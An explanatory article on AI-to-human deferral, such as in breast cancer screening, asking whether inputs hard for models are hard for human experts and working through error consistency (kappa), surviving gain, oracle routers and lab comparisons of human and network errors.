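# Whether inputs that are hard for AI models are also hard for human experts

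## What deferral is and what "hard" can mean

In deferral, an AI model makes the decision on inputs where its confidence is high and passes the others to a person. Breast cancer screening is a well-studied case. In some European programmes, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), a practice called double reading. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the human labour in a task where the vast majority of examinations are negative.

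*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an alternative that Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tested on past Dutch mammography examinations. For each examination, their model produced a probability of malignancy and an estimate of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model's output alone determined whether the woman should be recalled for further tests. When it was high, two radiologists read the scan as before. They set the cut-offs on half of 41,469 examinations and tested the rule on the other half. The model's output alone determined the result for 38% of the scans, and the overall results hardly changed. The hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per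 1,000, compared with 23.9.

Such a system depends on how well the radiologists read the scans that reach them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that at two German screening sites, a single radiologist found on average 87.2% of the cancers that screening detected and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. Those averages cover all scans, but a deferral rule sends radiologists only the scans on which the model was unsure. If those scans are also harder for radiologists, their accuracy on them will be below the average, and a planner who used the average would overestimate it. Leibig and colleagues could instead use the screening records, which held a radiologist's actual decision on every scan. Without such records, a planner has to know or guess whether inputs that are hard for the model are also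 hard for human experts.

### The parts of a deferral system

Model confidence is a score for how likely the model's answer is to be right. The simplest deferral rule sends a person every input for which this score is below a fixed threshold. Those inputs make up the deferred set. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

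For a yes-or-no question, a single score can serve as both answer and confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version with two thresholds on a score between 0 and 1. The model answers no below the lower threshold, answers yes above the upper one, and passes the case on in between. Leibig and colleagues' mammography system works this way. It treats scans with low scores as normal, triggers a warning for high scores, and leaves the scans in the middle to the radiologist. The thresholds greatly affect the workload. Across the settings tried at the two German sites, the share of scans the model correctly cleared by itself ranged from 44.5% to 73.8%.

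A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that answers scored 70% are right 70% of the time. Many models are not calibrated; Verboom notes that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. A threshold rule can still work with overconfident scores if the likely errors get the lowest ones, but it works poorly when scores barely vary. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small language models state their confidence in 2,100 decisions about students' explanations of maths problems, with a larger model in place of the person. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave only three values across all 2,100 decisions, so any threshold could do little to separate likely errors from the rest. Calibration matters more when a designer wants to compare the model's chance of being right on an input with the person's.

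For both models and people, accuracy means agreement with a reference label, the answer that researchers treat as correct, so a correct answer counts as an error if the label is wrong. Leibig and colleagues counted a scan as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it, and as normal if the woman had a clear follow-up at least 24 months later. Their data left out the cancers that screening missed altogether, so even careful labels like these have gaps.

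### Hard for the model

In the simplest sense, an input is hard for a model if the model gets it wrong. Researchers can establish this only afterwards, by checking the answer against a reference label, so a deferral rule has to rely on the model's confidence instead. Confidence can be the probability the model computes for its answer, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, or a number it gives when asked how confident it is.

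Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, also measure difficulty by the share of models in a reference group that get an input wrong. One of their examples is a competition question about a complex number. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answered it correctly, although three quarters of the reference models failed. Given seven rewordings with the same meaning, Qwen3-8B answered two correctly and three incorrectly, and gave no readable answer to the other two. The question was easy for this model if difficulty means error on the original wording, but hard if it means unstable answers or failure by other models.

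How hard an input is for a group of models only roughly predicts how hard it is for any one of them, so an input that is "hard for AI" may be easy for the model in a particular deferral system. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) compares how different models rank the same recordings by difficulty. The average correlation between two models was 0.51 with two emotional classes and 0.33 with five, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

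### Hard for people

For people too, the direct measure of difficulty is error against the reference label. Researchers can also use disagreement when several people judged the same input, and response time when the answers were timed. Burleigh had both. Three expert raters judged each of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on 213 of them. They took longer over the split decisions, but the correlation between disagreement and response time was only 0.323. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.565, for a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each. Everyone chose the same label for 3,565 of those photographs, so they are all equally easy when measured by disagreement, but people took longer over some than over others.

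Disagreement can also miss a hard question, because fifty people can agree on a wrong answer. Response time can be measured without a correct answer, so researchers can use it for questions of judgement. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), when two social media posts were closer in offensiveness, people took longer to compare them and language models wrote longer chains of reasoning.

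Expected difficulty is the weakest measure of hardness, at least when it is based on surface features of the text. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) tested features that people commonly assume make language hard, such as length, rare words and complex syntax. It used sentence pairs in which annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Together, these features explained less than 5% of the variation in annotators' disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in how hard the pairs were for models to learn. However, models tended to be less confident on pairs where annotators disagreed more. A study that sorts its inputs by presumed difficulty may therefore find no link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, even where a study of actual human judgements would find one.

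### When the measures conflict

One of the Dutch mammograms was easy as measured by the model's confidence, but hard as measured by the model's error, and the radiologists' disagreement suggests it was hard for people too. The first radiologist rated the 52-year-old woman's right breast as normal, and the second rated it as suspicious. After arbitration the programme recalled her, and doctors found ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The model had given the scan a probability of malignancy too low for a recall, with low uncertainty. A hybrid system would not have sent the scan to radiologists, because its rule uses only the model's confidence.

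The same mismatch occurs outside medicine. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), a study of judgements about physical events in videos, found that models were often confident where people were uncertain.

Some studies count how often people and models err on the same inputs, and others correlate a human difficulty score with a model's. The gain from deferral depends instead on how accurate people are on the inputs where the model's confidence is low. A strong correlation does not determine that accuracy. If people are right on 99% of the model's easiest inputs and 97% of its hardest, people and the model may rank the inputs by difficulty in exactly the same order, but people are still an excellent fallback.

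### Why difficulty may be shared

The most obvious shared cause is an input that lacks information anyone would need. Some breast cancers are found only between two screening rounds. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* lists the usual reasons: dense tissue hid the tumour, the tumour looked like normal tissue, or it grew quickly after the scan. No reader can find a tumour that was not there at the time of the scan. Dense tissue may well hinder both people and models, since Verboom's model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

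Ambiguity is another shared cause. Toborek and colleagues mention unclear wording and missing context among the reasons annotators disagree. In Burleigh's data, the raters split where a student's explanation was borderline under the marking criterion, and all three small models reported lower confidence on those decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's average confidence was 0.909 on unanimous decisions and 0.833 on split ones. Ambiguity also distorts measured human accuracy. Burleigh used the majority verdict of the three raters as the reference label, so one rater counts as wrong on every split decision, and the raters' accuracy on those decisions is always two thirds, however sound their reasoning.

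People and models can also do badly on the same inputs. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanoma when the tumour has no pigment, and so passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer. A model's low confidence is therefore not evidence that a person would judge the case well.

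### Why it may not be

A model may fail on a subject that people know well because its training data contained little about it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested five French speakers on the six quiz topics where language models did worst. The speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models stayed close to random guessing at every level, so beginner questions were about as hard for them as expert ones. Five people are a small sample, but the difference between the two patterns is hard to attribute to chance alone.

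Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In the spelling puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. Models can also solve items that people miss. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

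How hard a case is for a human expert also depends on the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly clear) dropped from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Time pressure can have a similar effect. Such errors depend on the radiologist's state as well as the scan, so they can occur on scans that are easy for the model, which weakens the link between human and model difficulty.

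The strongest reason to expect a difference is that the person may have information the model lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a model that uses a patient's vital signs, while the doctor can also take an oral medical history. A case that can't be decided from the vital signs may become simple after the doctor asks the patient two questions. Experiments that show people and models the same image remove this advantage, so their results may overstate how often cases in a clinic are hard for both.

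### Who counts as an expert

An expert is ordinarily someone whose training and work include the task, such as a radiologist reading mammograms or a fraud analyst reviewing payments. In research on deferral, the word is used more loosely for whoever receives the deferred inputs. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the "experts" are three pools of labels that members of the public gave to small photographs. Mou and colleagues use simulated experts throughout. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a human whose chance of error at each step depends on the amount of work already done, not on the input's difficulty. Such a simulation cannot show whether people struggle with the same inputs as the model.

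Many of the studies with real participants test students or paid online raters, and their results may not carry over to professionals. Some of a rater's errors come from inattention. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators of the photograph set who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Such errors occur on easy and hard inputs alike, which makes difficulty look less shared between models and people. Professional training should remove many errors that stem from ignorance, but it can do little when a scan does not show the tumour. Experts' remaining errors may therefore be more concentrated on inputs that everyone gets wrong. This is a conjecture, and the opposite could be true in fields where experts use information that the model lacks.

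Records of professionals at work would be the natural test, but they can leave out the cases that are easy for the model. Leitão and colleagues describe fraud detection, where analysts have time to review only a small fraction of purchases, perhaps 5%, and see the ones on which the model was least confident. Their records contain almost nothing about how they would have done on the easy ones.

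## How shared difficulty reduces the gain from deferral

When a person and a model judge the same cases, the cases fall into four groups: both right, only the person right, only the model right, and both wrong. In an invented example, a radiologist and a model read the same 1,000 scans. The radiologist is right on 850 and the model on 900. These totals don't determine how many scans both got wrong. The radiologist could be right on all 100 scans that the model got wrong, or on none of them. The table shows two possibilities between these extremes.

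| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 798 |
| Only the radiologist right | 85 | 52 |
| Only the model right | 135 | 102 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 48 |

If the errors are independent, the radiologist is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, and so correctly reads 85 of the 100 cases the model gets wrong. If the errors overlap as in the right-hand column, the radiologist correctly reads only 52 of them. The radiologist's average accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the model's, so a hospital that knew only these averages could not tell which column described its situation.

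### Measuring the overlap

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a single number for this overlap, which they called error consistency. They wanted to find out whether people and neural networks use the same strategy to recognise objects, and reasoned that two judges who share a strategy should make errors on the same images. Their measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, computed on whether each answer was right or wrong rather than on the answer itself.

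The observed agreement is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Some agreement arises by chance, because two accurate judges will both be right most of the time even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. For human accuracy h and model accuracy m,

chance agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

The term hm is the probability that two independent judges are both right, and (1 − h)(1 − m) is the probability that they are both wrong. Then

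κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. In the column with overlapping errors, the radiologist and the model agree on 798 + 48 = 846 scans, so κ is (0.846 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.3. This means their agreement is 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A κ of zero means independent errors, and a negative κ means each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong.

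The correction for chance matters most when both judges are good. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 90.5% of cases. Their κ would be zero, but someone who saw only the 90.5% might conclude that they find the same cases hard.

κ also treats two wrong answers as agreement when the answers differ. If a photograph shows a cat, the person says "dog" and the model says "bear", both have failed and the case counts towards their agreement. This suits the study of deferral, because a wrong answer from the person is no help to the system, whatever the model's wrong answer was. A κ from a small number of cases is imprecise, however, and κ cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ (its maximum in the example is 0.77).

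### From κ to the errors a person can correct

Many studies report κ and the two accuracies but not the four counts. Simple algebra recovers the counts. The chance of disagreement between independent judges is

h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

which is 0.22 in the example. By the definition of κ, the real disagreement is (1 − κ) times this amount. It consists of the cases where only the person is right and the cases where only the model is right. The difference between those two shares must be h − m, because the cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies. Knowing the sum and the difference of the two shares is enough to find each of them. The share of cases on which only the person is right comes to

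h(1 − m) − κ[h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)] / 2

Dividing this by the model's error rate, 1 − m, gives the person's accuracy on the model's errors:

h − κ[h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)] / [2(1 − m)]

With h = 0.85 and m = 0.90, the person corrects a fraction 0.85 − 1.1κ of the model's errors. At κ = 0.07, that is 77%, not much worse than the 85% expected if their errors were independent. At κ = 0.3, which may sound low, it is 52%, little better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

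This is almost invisible in the radiologist's overall accuracy. At κ = 0.3, the radiologist is right on 52% of the scans the model got wrong and 89% of those it got right. The second group is nine times as large, so a rise of less than four points there offsets a fall of 33 points on the scans the model got wrong.

The effect of a given κ also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model improves to 98% accuracy while the radiologist stays at 85%. With a κ of 0.07, the radiologist now corrects only 56% of the model's errors, compared with 77% before. The model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 scans, so a few extra shared errors are a large fraction of the total. A low κ is therefore weak reassurance about a very accurate model unless the accuracies are also known. Studies that average κ over several tasks or difficulty levels are harder to interpret, because the conversion from κ to the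 share of errors corrected is exact only when the accuracies and κ are measured on the same cases.

### κ as a rate of copying

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive way to read κ. They imagine two judges, one of whom copies the other on some fraction of cases and decides independently on the rest. Copying here means being right when the other judge is right and wrong when the other is wrong. They prove that if both judges are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying.

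Suppose a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and κ is 0.3. When the model is wrong, the person copies the error with probability 0.3 and otherwise decides independently, with a 90% chance of being right. The person's accuracy on the model's errors is therefore 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. In general it is h(1 − κ), which the longer formula also gives when h and m are equal.

When the accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the example of the radiologist and the model, the factor is 0.82 if the radiologist does the copying, so a κ of 0.3 corresponds to copying on about 37% of scans. Correct answers copied from the model then make up 33 of the 85 percentage points of the radiologist's accuracy. Copying can't produce a correct answer on a scan that the model gets wrong, so the radiologist's accuracy on those scans is the remaining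 52%, as found above. The factor would be different if the model copied the radiologist, because Klein and colleagues' formula is not symmetrical.

The copying is only a way to picture the statistics. In most studies of error overlap, neither judge sees the other's answers, and the "copied" errors come from shared causes, such as a tumour hidden by dense tissue. A κ of 0.3 does not show that 30% of cases have such a cause and the rest have none, because the same κ could arise if many cases were each slightly harder for both judges.

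### What the model's confidence leaves out

A system can only send people the cases on which the model's confidence is low. If it could send them exactly the cases the model gets wrong, human accuracy on those cases would determine the gain from deferral.

Suppose the hospital defers the 200 scans with the lowest confidence. The model is right on 95% of the 800 scans it keeps and 70% of the 200 it defers, which again makes 900 right answers. The deferred set contains 60 of the model's 100 errors. The other 40 are confident errors, which no radiologist will see or correct. The deferred set also contains 140 scans that the model read correctly. A radiologist can't improve on those readings, and any mistake makes the result worse.

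The overlap of errors does not determine how accurate the radiologist will be on the deferred scans. With κ = 0.3, the radiologist makes 150 errors in 1,000 scans and shares 48 of them with the model. In the best case, only eight of the radiologist's errors are in the deferred set, because at most 40 of the shared errors can be among the scans the model keeps. The radiologist is then right on 96% of the deferred scans. In the worst case, all 150 errors are in the deferred set, and the radiologist is right on only 25% of it. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the same accuracies, κ and deferral rule.

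If we also assume that the radiologist's accuracy depends on whether the model is right but not on how confident it is, the radiologist would be right on 52% of the 60 model errors and 89% of the 140 correct answers, or roughly 78% of the deferred set. This estimate is probably too high if the model's low confidence reflects something that also makes scans harder for people, because the radiologist may then be right on fewer than 89% of the deferred scans that the model read correctly. If the model's confidence is low for a reason that does not affect people, such as an unfamiliar type of scanner, the estimate may be too low.

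### How much of the expected gain survives

A planner who knows only the radiologist's average accuracy would expect 85% of the deferred scans to be right, which is 170 out of 200. The model alone would get 140 of them right, so the expected gain is 30 cases. The surviving share, which is not a standard term, is the real gain divided by this expected gain:

surviving share = (human accuracy on the deferred set − model accuracy on the deferred set) / (human accuracy on all inputs − model accuracy on the deferred set)

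The number of deferred cases cancels out, so the surviving share can be compared between systems that defer different numbers of cases. The share is meaningful only when the planner expects a gain, which requires the person's average accuracy to exceed the model's accuracy on the deferred set.

| Human accuracy on the deferred set | Right answers out of 200 | Gain over the model alone | Surviving share |
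|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 170 | 30 | 100% |
| 80% | 160 | 20 | 67% |
| 75% | 150 | 10 | 33% |
| 70% | 140 | 0 | 0% |
| 65% | 130 | −10 | −33% |

If the radiologist is right on 75% of the deferred scans, the gain from deferral falls from 30 correct scans to 10. If the radiologist is right on only 65%, the system gets 890 scans right, compared with 900 for the model alone and the 930 the planner expected. The hospital would then have done better to accept the model's uncertain answers.

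A fall of ten percentage points in human accuracy removes two thirds of the gain because the radiologist was expected to be only 15 points more accurate than the model. If the model had been right on just 35% of the deferred scans, the expected difference would have been 50 points, and the same fall would have left 80% of the gain. Shared difficulty therefore removes the largest share of the gain when the model's low-confidence answers are still fairly accurate. Deferring to an expert who is weak on hard inputs may be well worthwhile when the model is nearly guessing, but of no use when the model is only less sure than usual.

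Shared difficulty affects how many cases a designer should defer. Raising the confidence threshold adds cases on which the model does better, so the person's advantage over the model shrinks as more cases are deferred. Suppose the hospital defers another 100 scans, and the model is right on 85% of them. If the radiologist's average accuracy is also 85%, a planner who relies on that average would expect deferring these scans to leave accuracy unchanged. But if the scans are even slightly harder than average for the radiologist, deferring them takes time and adds errors.

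The radiologist's average accuracy is misleading partly because it includes scans the radiologist wouldn't read in the deferral system. If the model defers 20% of scans, a radiologist who is right on 85% of all scans but only 75% of the deferred ones must be right on 87.5% of the rest. The model handles those easier scans, so the radiologist's accuracy on them raises the average that the planner relies on but doesn't improve the system's accuracy.

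The surviving share is hard to measure precisely. If a hospital tested a radiologist on 200 deferred scans and found 75% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Even if the model's accuracy were known exactly, the true effect of deferral could be anywhere from 2 fewer correct readings to 22 more, and the surviving share anywhere from slightly below zero to 73%. Small studies of human accuracy on low-confidence cases can therefore easily fail to show whether deferring to a human is useful.

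These figures count every mistake equally. In breast screening, a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless recall, and a radiologist could make more mistakes in total than the model while missing fewer cancers. A hospital that cares about the difference would need to calculate the gain separately for women with and without cancer, or weight the two kinds of error differently.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

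Deferring a case changes the outcome only if either the human or the model is right, but not both. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study with human raters, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) use "opportunity" for the share of cases that only the human gets right. The risk is the share that only the model gets right. In the radiology example, the opportunity is 8.5% and the risk is 13.5% if errors are independent, but they fall to 5.2% and 10.2% if κ = 0.3.

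The gain of any deferral rule over the model alone is the number of opportunity cases it defers minus the number of risk cases. If the radiologist were right on 85% of the deferred cases the model got wrong and 85% of those it got right, the hospital's rule would correct 51 of the 60 model errors and spoil 21 of the 140 correct answers, for an expected gain of 30. If the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred set is 75%, the gain of 10 might come from 35 corrections and 25 spoiled answers. A small net gain can therefore involve many changed decisions, which matter to the patients concerned even if the total number of correct answers is similar.

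An oracle router is a hypothetical rule that picks a correct answer whenever either judge has one. Its accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, which is the same as the human's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the better judge is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. In the example, the model is the better judge, so the oracle's gain is the opportunity, which is 85 cases with independent errors, 77 at κ = 0.07 and 52 at κ = 0.3.

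If the two judges' accuracies stay the same, each additional error they share lowers both the opportunity and the risk by one case. Shi and colleagues call the number of shared errors above the chance level the excess joint error. In the example, the radiologist and the model share 48 errors and chance would produce 15, so the excess is 33. When the judges are equally accurate, the oracle's gain is h(1 − h)(1 − κ), so a κ of 0.3 removes 30% of the gain possible with independent errors. In the example, where the accuracies differ, the same κ removes 39%.

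Even with independent errors, the hospital would expect only 30 cases from its confidence rule, far fewer than the oracle's 85. The radiologist would have corrected 34 of the model's 40 confident errors but never sees them. Another 21 cases are lost because the radiologist gets wrong some deferred cases that the model had right. Better confidence scores could reduce both losses, as could a rule that also predicted when the radiologist was likely to be wrong. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes a related distinction between complementarity potential, the improvement that a human and a model make possible, and complementarity effect, the improvement that they achieve.

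A large oracle gain can come from luck, so it is not in itself evidence that a person knows something the model does not. If a coin toss replaced the radiologist on a yes-or-no question, it would be right on about half of the model's 100 errors. The opportunity would then be about 5%, and an oracle router would raise accuracy from 90% to about 95%. No real rule could achieve any of this gain, because nothing distinguishes the cases the coin gets right. Some of the opportunity in any study with human judges is luck of this kind, particularly when people are unsure and the question has few possible answers, so the oracle gain is an upper limit on the real gain but a poor forecast of it.

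### When merging both judgements helps

A system can also ask both the person and the model about every case and merge their answers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a mixed pair is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of models. The result depends on the difference in accuracy and the correlation between the judges, both of which also matter for deferral.

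In the mathematical model by Steyvers and colleagues, each judge forms an internal score for every possible label. The correct label scores higher on average, but random variation sometimes gives a wrong label the highest score. Two judges' scores are correlated if an image that misleads one tends to mislead the other in the same direction. This correlation, written ρ, describes graded scores for each label, so it is not interchangeable with κ.

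The accuracy of a pair then depends on how far the correct label stands out after the two sets of scores have been merged. If r measures this distance in units of the random variation, the accuracy with L possible labels is

∫ Φ(x)^(L − 1) φ(x − r) dx

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed score is below x. The integral is the probability that the correct label's score is higher than the other L − 1 scores. It increases with r, so we can compare two pairs by their values of r alone.

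Let a_H and a_M stand for how strongly the human's and the model's scores favour the correct label, and σ for the size of the random variation. For two people, two models and a mixed pair, the values are

r_HH = (a_H / σ) √[2 / (1 + ρ_HH)]

r_MM = (a_M / σ) √[2 / (1 + ρ_MM)]

r_HM = (1 / σ) √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2a_H a_M ρ_HM) / (1 − ρ_HM²)]

A mixed pair of one person and one model is the most accurate if and only if r_HM is greater than both r_HH and r_MM. When the person and the model are equally strong, this means that their judgments must be less correlated with each other than those of two people or those of two models. When one of them is weaker, a lower correlation has to make up for the difference.

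Steyvers and colleagues tested this on photographs with varying amounts of added visual noise. Their data contained 28,997 classifications by 145 participants and the outputs of five image-recognition networks, which they had trained on the noisy images to different degrees. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs of a person and a network did better only when the two had fairly similar accuracy. They compared these results with a theoretical range based on correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks.

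If a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and the correlations are those just given, the formula implies that the mixed pair is the most accurate when the model's own accuracy is between about 79% and 93%. If the correlation between the person and the model were zero, the range would widen to between about 69% and 99%. These percentages are illustrative, since the experiment used 16 categories of object, but they show how a moderate correlation can rule out a model that would otherwise have been a useful partner.

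Within the range, even the less accurate judge is useful. A network that did worse than a person could still be a better partner for that person than a second person, because its errors were more independent of the first person's. Comparing the network with a second person is relevant to double reading in breast screening, where a model might replace one of the two radiologists. This is a stricter test than asking whether the pair is better than either judge alone, because under the formula an ideal combination can give a useless partner no weight and so is never less accurate than its better member.

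Correlation is harmful except when one judge is so much weaker than the other that the ratio of their strengths is below ρ_HM. In that case, a further increase in the correlation makes the mixed pair more accurate. The weaker judge's scores then contain little information about the correct label but a good deal about the random variation in the stronger judge's scores, and an ideal combination can subtract that variation. Deferral cannot do this because it uses one judge's answer and discards the other's.

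A later paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, adapts Steyvers and colleagues' model to language models and estimates the correlation between people and language models from data. Shared knowledge also matters when a person sees the model's recommendation before deciding. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) find in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the effect of a recommendation depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already knows. An accurate recommendation is of little use to someone who would have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

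Merging avoids one weakness of deferral, because a person can object to the model's confident errors as well as its uncertain answers. However, the person has to judge every case. In the radiology example, that means reading 1,000 scans instead of 200, which gives up the saving in labour that made deferral attractive.

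## Laboratory tests of whether people and networks misjudge the same images

The κ values of 0.07 and 0.3 in the radiology example are close to the first ones that researchers measured for object recognition, in laboratory experiments where people and neural networks named the objects in the same images. Because the conditions were tightly controlled, these experiments give the cleanest measurements of whether people and networks make errors on the same images, but those conditions are far from those of a working deferral system.

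### The first measurements

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested error consistency on answers from an earlier experiment with ten people. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. People make few errors on ordinary photographs, so most of the images were altered. The altered images were 160 line drawings made with an edge detector, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the combined images, an answer was correct if it named the shape.

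The networks were sixteen standard image classifiers and CORnet-S, a recurrent network (one that reprocesses its own earlier output) with a design inspired by the primate visual system. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks assign probabilities to 1,000 narrow categories, so the researchers combined these into broader ones. For example, they averaged the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get a score for "dog".

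On the images with conflicting shape and texture, κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.068. It averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design. CORnet-S's κ with people was 0.066, no higher than ResNet-50's, while that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, was slightly higher at 0.080. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or images with conflicting textures.

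Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Their errors were almost independent, which looks encouraging for deferral. The ten people named the shape correctly on an average of 77.5% of the images, and ResNet-50 did so on 18%. With a κ of 0.068, the formula from the previous section implies that people were right on roughly 75% of the network's errors.

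However, ResNet-50 got 82% of the images wrong, so human accuracy on its errors could not differ much from human accuracy overall. The same figures imply that people were right on about 90% of the few images that the network got right. Those images were therefore clearly easier for people too, although a κ of 0.068 sounds like almost no relation.

### Unequal accuracies limit κ

Two judges whose accuracies are h and m must disagree on at least |h − m| of the images. Dividing this minimum by the disagreement expected by chance gives the highest κ they can reach:

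maximum κ = 1 − |h − m| / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

For accuracies of 77.5% and 18%, the maximum κ is 0.12, so the measured 0.068 was more than half of what was possible. On the line drawings, people were right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 only 14%, which limited κ to about 0.05 and made a value near zero almost inevitable. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were each right on 18% of the images with conflicting textures, so their κ could have reached 1.

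Geirhos and colleagues had themselves derived limits on κ, but the limits matter a great deal for the comparison between 0.068 and 0.331. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network, so their κ should be higher even before anyone considers their strategies. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, likewise attribute the low values at least partly to the difference in accuracy. They derive a limit that depends only on d, the difference between the two accuracies:

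κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

A pair can reach this limit only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of networks trained to be more human-like. ResNet-50 relies mostly on texture, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with altered textures. As the share of decisions based on shape rose from about 21% to 81%, κ with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Networks that rely on shape are also more accurate on these images, which raises the maximum κ. Some of the increase therefore probably reflects better accuracy rather than a closer match between the images that are hard for networks and those that are hard for people.

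Klein and colleagues prove that κ is zero when one judge is perfect, whatever the other's accuracy. For example, if a person is right on every image and a network is right on 60%, they disagree on 40% of the images, exactly as many as expected by chance. A perfect person is the best possible fallback when the network defers, yet κ is the same as for two mediocre judges with independent errors.

Because of the limit, a low κ is weaker evidence that people and networks use different strategies, but the error counts still hold. People named the shape in about three quarters of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong. This result is hard to apply elsewhere, because nobody would build a deferral system around a network that fails on four images out of five, and a more accurate network may make very different errors.

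### Accuracy caught up, but a gap in errors remained

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared people with much stronger networks. They used 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images and tested 52 networks on the same images. Five of the sets each contained one kind of altered image: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, images in the style of paintings, or images with conflicting shape and texture. Most of the other twelve varied the strength of an alteration such as noise, blur, rotation or reduced contrast.

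People sat in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. Several people judged every image, so the researchers could also calculate κ between people.

The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but they came less close to matching human errors.

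| Network | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate network and clearly outperformed people overall, but its κ was lower than ResNet-50's. It and the average person were both right or both wrong on 76.4% of the images, the highest share among the 52 networks, so it would have seemed the most human-like without κ's correction for chance.

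CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text from the web, had the highest κ. Networks with larger training sets generally had higher values, but Noisy Student's result shows that a large training set is not enough for a high κ. The researchers could not fully explain CLIP's result. When they trained a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP, neither its accuracy nor its consistency with people improved much.

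The average over all 17 sets combines two patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting textures), people were still more accurate than most networks, and κ was strongly correlated with a network's accuracy. On the other twelve, the best networks were more accurate than people, and κ did not increase with accuracy.

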